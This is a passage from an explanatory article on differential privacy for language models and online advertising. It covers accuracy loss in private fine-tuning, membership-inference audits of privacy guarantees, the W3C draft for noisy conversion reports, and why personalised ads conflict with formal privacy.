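*DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that even small amounts of noise in a large language model's weights can damage what it learned before fine-tuning. The paper proposes updating only some of the model's layers and using synthetic data to choose them, so that the choice adds nothing to the total privacy loss.

Differential privacy also reduces factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They chose test articles about AI and science that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They gave the fine-tuned model each title, had it write the article, and used software to split the result into claims and check each one against the real article.

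| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. On the AI articles, the model at ε = 8 did no better than the one that had never seen them, and the small difference between them could be chance. Five graduate students rated claims from 30 of the AI topics. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims, but only 32% of those from the private model at ε = 16.

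Ramesh and colleagues found that differentially private models tended to replace missing facts with false ones. A fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it at all, and under stricter privacy limits even the highest frequencies they tested weren't enough. An advertiser's product details might appear in only a few records, so a private model that wrote its ads could get the interest rate on a loan wrong. However, the researchers used encyclopaedia articles in their tests, and a model that only ranks ads doesn't have to state facts.

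Training a model privately from the start also makes it perform much worse. Ramesh and colleagues tested VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2. It was less accurate on facts than Google's ordinary Gemma models, and it performs about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

In the fine-tuning experiments, differential privacy protected individual sequences of 512 tokens. A chat history of 10,000 tokens would fill about 20 such sequences, so a guarantee of ε = 8 for each could weaken to ε = 160 for the whole history. Protecting a chatbot user's whole history at ε = 8 would therefore reduce accuracy more than these experiments show.

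A less computationally demanding alternative may be to skip the formal guarantee. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced privacy risks about as much as DP-SGD did. But LLaMA2-7B memorised ten-digit numbers when fine-tuned with LoRA, so this doesn't hold for every dataset. Du and colleagues warn that stronger attacks may defeat such informal defences. A correctly applied DP limit still holds when attacks improve.

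### Checking the promise with attacks

Programming mistakes can break a guarantee that is correct on paper, so researchers audit private training by attacking the result. They run a membership inference attack and compare its true-positive rate (TPR) with its false-positive rate (FPR). If δ is small enough to ignore, the two rates show that the real ε is at least:

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

In the earlier invented example, an attack flagged 51 of 1,000 people whose records were in the training data (5.1%) and 9 of 9,000 whose records weren't (0.1%). The real ε is therefore at least ln(5.1/0.1), or about 3.9. If the company had promised ε = 1, it would have been wrong, because the attack should then have flagged at most about three members. A proper audit would repeat the test many times to rule out luck.

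If the company had promised ε = 8, the same result wouldn't contradict that promise. It wouldn't confirm it either, because an audit can only disprove a guarantee, and a better attack might find more leakage.

Real attacks often achieve far less than the formula allows. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses an attacker who, unlike the one in the definition, doesn't already know the rest of the data. For one common method of choosing privately among several options, with ε = 7.5, it proves that this attacker would be right about certain groups of people at most 52.5% of the time, compared with the 99.9% the formula allows. This result doesn't automatically carry over to DP-SGD or to people with unusual records.

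An attack also becomes harder if the attacker has to guess more. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) limits the attacker's chance of success based on ε and what that chance was before seeing the result. A random guess at a ten-digit number has a one in 10 billion chance of being right. Even at ε = 8, a model could raise that to at most about one in 3.4 million, plus δ. So an ε too weak to hide whether the tenant was in the data can still prevent someone from extracting the tenant's phone number.

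There is less evidence from attacks on differentially private LLMs. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) says it is unclear how well these models protect data in practice, and notes that an earlier audit tested only one privacy budget and few fine-tuning methods. The paper tests more of both. None of these studies attacked a live advertising system.

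### Noisy conversion reports

Reports to advertisers suit differential privacy better than models do, because a total over thousands of people barely changes when someone adds a little noise. The draft standard from the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, would build this into browsers:

1. When a site shows the tenant the loan ad, it asks the browser to save a record of the impression on the device.
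2. When the tenant applies for the loan, the lender's site asks the browser for a report. The browser looks for matching impressions and returns an encrypted report.
3. The lender sends a batch of these reports to an aggregation service, where two operators add them up with multi-party computation. Neither can read the reports unless they cooperate.
4. The service adds noise to the totals and sends them to the lender.

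The browser returns a valid report even if it finds no matching ad, so the lender learns nothing just from receiving a report. People can also switch the system off without sites being able to tell.

The amount of noise depends on how much one report can add to the total. If each application counts as 1 and the lender chooses ε = 0.5, the noise shifts the total by an average of 2, up or down. That hardly affects a total of 500 applications. If the lender instead totals loan amounts of up to $10,000 each, the average shift is $20,000, which would make a total from three borrowers useless.

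To stop the lender from averaging the noise away, each browser keeps a privacy budget for each advertiser's site and each week of saved impressions. With a weekly budget of 2, the lender could get four reports at ε = 0.5 that use the ads the tenant saw that week. After that, the browser would ignore those ads without notifying the lender. *Cookie Monster* (2024), whose method of budgeting on the device resembles the W3C draft's, shows that a browser can often deduct less than the full ε. In the draft, for instance, the browser deducts nothing for a week with no matching ads.

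The budget limits what one site can learn about one browser profile in one week. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop has two budgets, and each new week of impressions gets a new one. Sites that recognise the same person from an email address could also pool what they learn. Ten cooperating sites with a budget of 1 each would have a combined budget of 10.

*Big Bird* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the guarantee for each site, even when sites don't cooperate. First, sites respond to one another's results. For example, a rival lender may learn from its reports, improve its ads and win the tenant's application. This changes the data that the first lender can see, but no budget accounts for it. Second, limits that several sites share can leak information, because one site's reports may go blank after others have used up the allowance.

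*Big Bird* therefore proposes a global budget across all sites, which is now part of the W3C draft. But this budget has to be many times larger than the budget for a single site, or ordinary browsing would exhaust it. According to the draft, the global budget can't provide meaningful protection on its own and serves as a backstop against coordinated attacks.

### Where the W3C standard stands

The latest draft is dated 10 September 2026. Google is removing a similar tool in Chrome, the Attribution Reporting API, along with most of the Privacy Sandbox. According to Lin's notice to Chrome developers, 19.7% of page loads still used it in June 2026. Chrome's developers announced in December 2025 that they would prototype the W3C version (Chromestatus (2025), in *Intent to Prototype*).

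The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web technologies, welcomed the draft's decision to match ads with purchases on the device. Its review record, *WG New Spec* (2026), also lists about a dozen concerns, including that the draft lets each browser choose its own ε. Martin Thomson, an editor of the draft who works at Mozilla, replied that this was deliberate because browsers wanted to compete on privacy. A TAG member suggested making Chrome's setting the minimum level of protection. The strength of the guarantee can't be known until browsers publish their ε values.

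The TAG also asked the editors to consider raising the minimum batch size from 20 reports. Thomson answered that the guarantee doesn't depend on batch size, since a site might already know what every other report contains. A minimum of 1 would give largely the same protection. This is also why the lender could subtract two audiences of 25,000.

Some objections concern the idea itself. When the W3C's Privacy Working Group discussed the proposal in July, one reviewer considered it technically good but didn't want it on the web, and others objected to standardising industry practices that don't benefit users. A TAG member also asked whether the system would turn browsers into data processors for advertising. Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* reports that the pressure group Movement for an Open Web fears browser companies would gain too much control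 over how advertisers measure results. The TAG hadn't completed its review by 23 November.

Even a finished standard would cover only part of the tenant's case. It matches ads and purchases within one browser, so it would not link a loan ad in a chatbot's phone app to a loan application made on a laptop. It would not prevent a lender from also using a pixel that reports individual visitors.

### Patterns that hold for everyone

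Differential privacy limits how much more a result can reveal about the tenant when their record is in the data than when it is left out. It doesn't limit what people can conclude about the tenant from facts about other people. Suppose a platform trains a click model privately and learns that people who ask about eviction often click on loan ads, which it would have learned without the tenant's record. When the tenant asks about eviction, the platform can still infer from this pattern that they may be short of money.

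Differentially private training (DP-SGD) is designed to hide individual records while still letting a model learn general patterns, without which it would be useless. But a platform that profiles people relies mostly on such patterns, so private training wouldn't stop it from guessing someone's age from their writing.

### Why a personalised ad can't be private in this sense

The definition also conflicts with personalisation. If the result is the ad on the tenant's screen, the definition allows the tenant's data to have only a small effect on each ad's chance of appearing. In the example from the previous section, the loan ad reached 40% of people behind on their rent and 1% of everyone else. The first chance is 40 times the second, so showing the ad once requires an ε of at least ln(40), or about 3.7.

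At ε = 1, one chance could be at most 2.7 times the other. The platform would have two ways to comply, starting from the same 10,000 users, of whom 200 are behind on rent:

| Rule for showing the loan ad | People behind on rent who see it | Other people who see it |
|---|---|---|
| Original targeting, ε = 3.7 | 80 | 98 |
| ε = 1, same reach among other people | 5 | 98 |
| ε = 1, same reach among people behind on rent | 80 | 1,442 |

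Either the ad misses nearly everyone it was meant for, or the lender pays to show it to many people who don't need it. This trade-off is for a single ad. If each ad used ε = 1, a hundred ads would bring the total ε to 100.

Researchers therefore use weaker definitions that exempt what a person is shown. In 2014 Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed joint differential privacy, which requires that the results everyone else receives, taken together, reveal little about the tenant. The tenant's own result can depend on the tenant's data without limit. Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov had taken a similar approach to Netflix film ratings in 2009, adding noise to the statistics that all users shared, then combining those statistics with each person's own ratings to make recommendations.

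An ad platform could do the same by training its click model with differential privacy and then applying it to the tenant's chats. Other users could then learn little about the tenant from their own ads. But the definition exempts the ads shown to the tenant, so the loan ad could still reveal information to a flatmate who sees it, a browser extension that copies it or the lender that receives the click.
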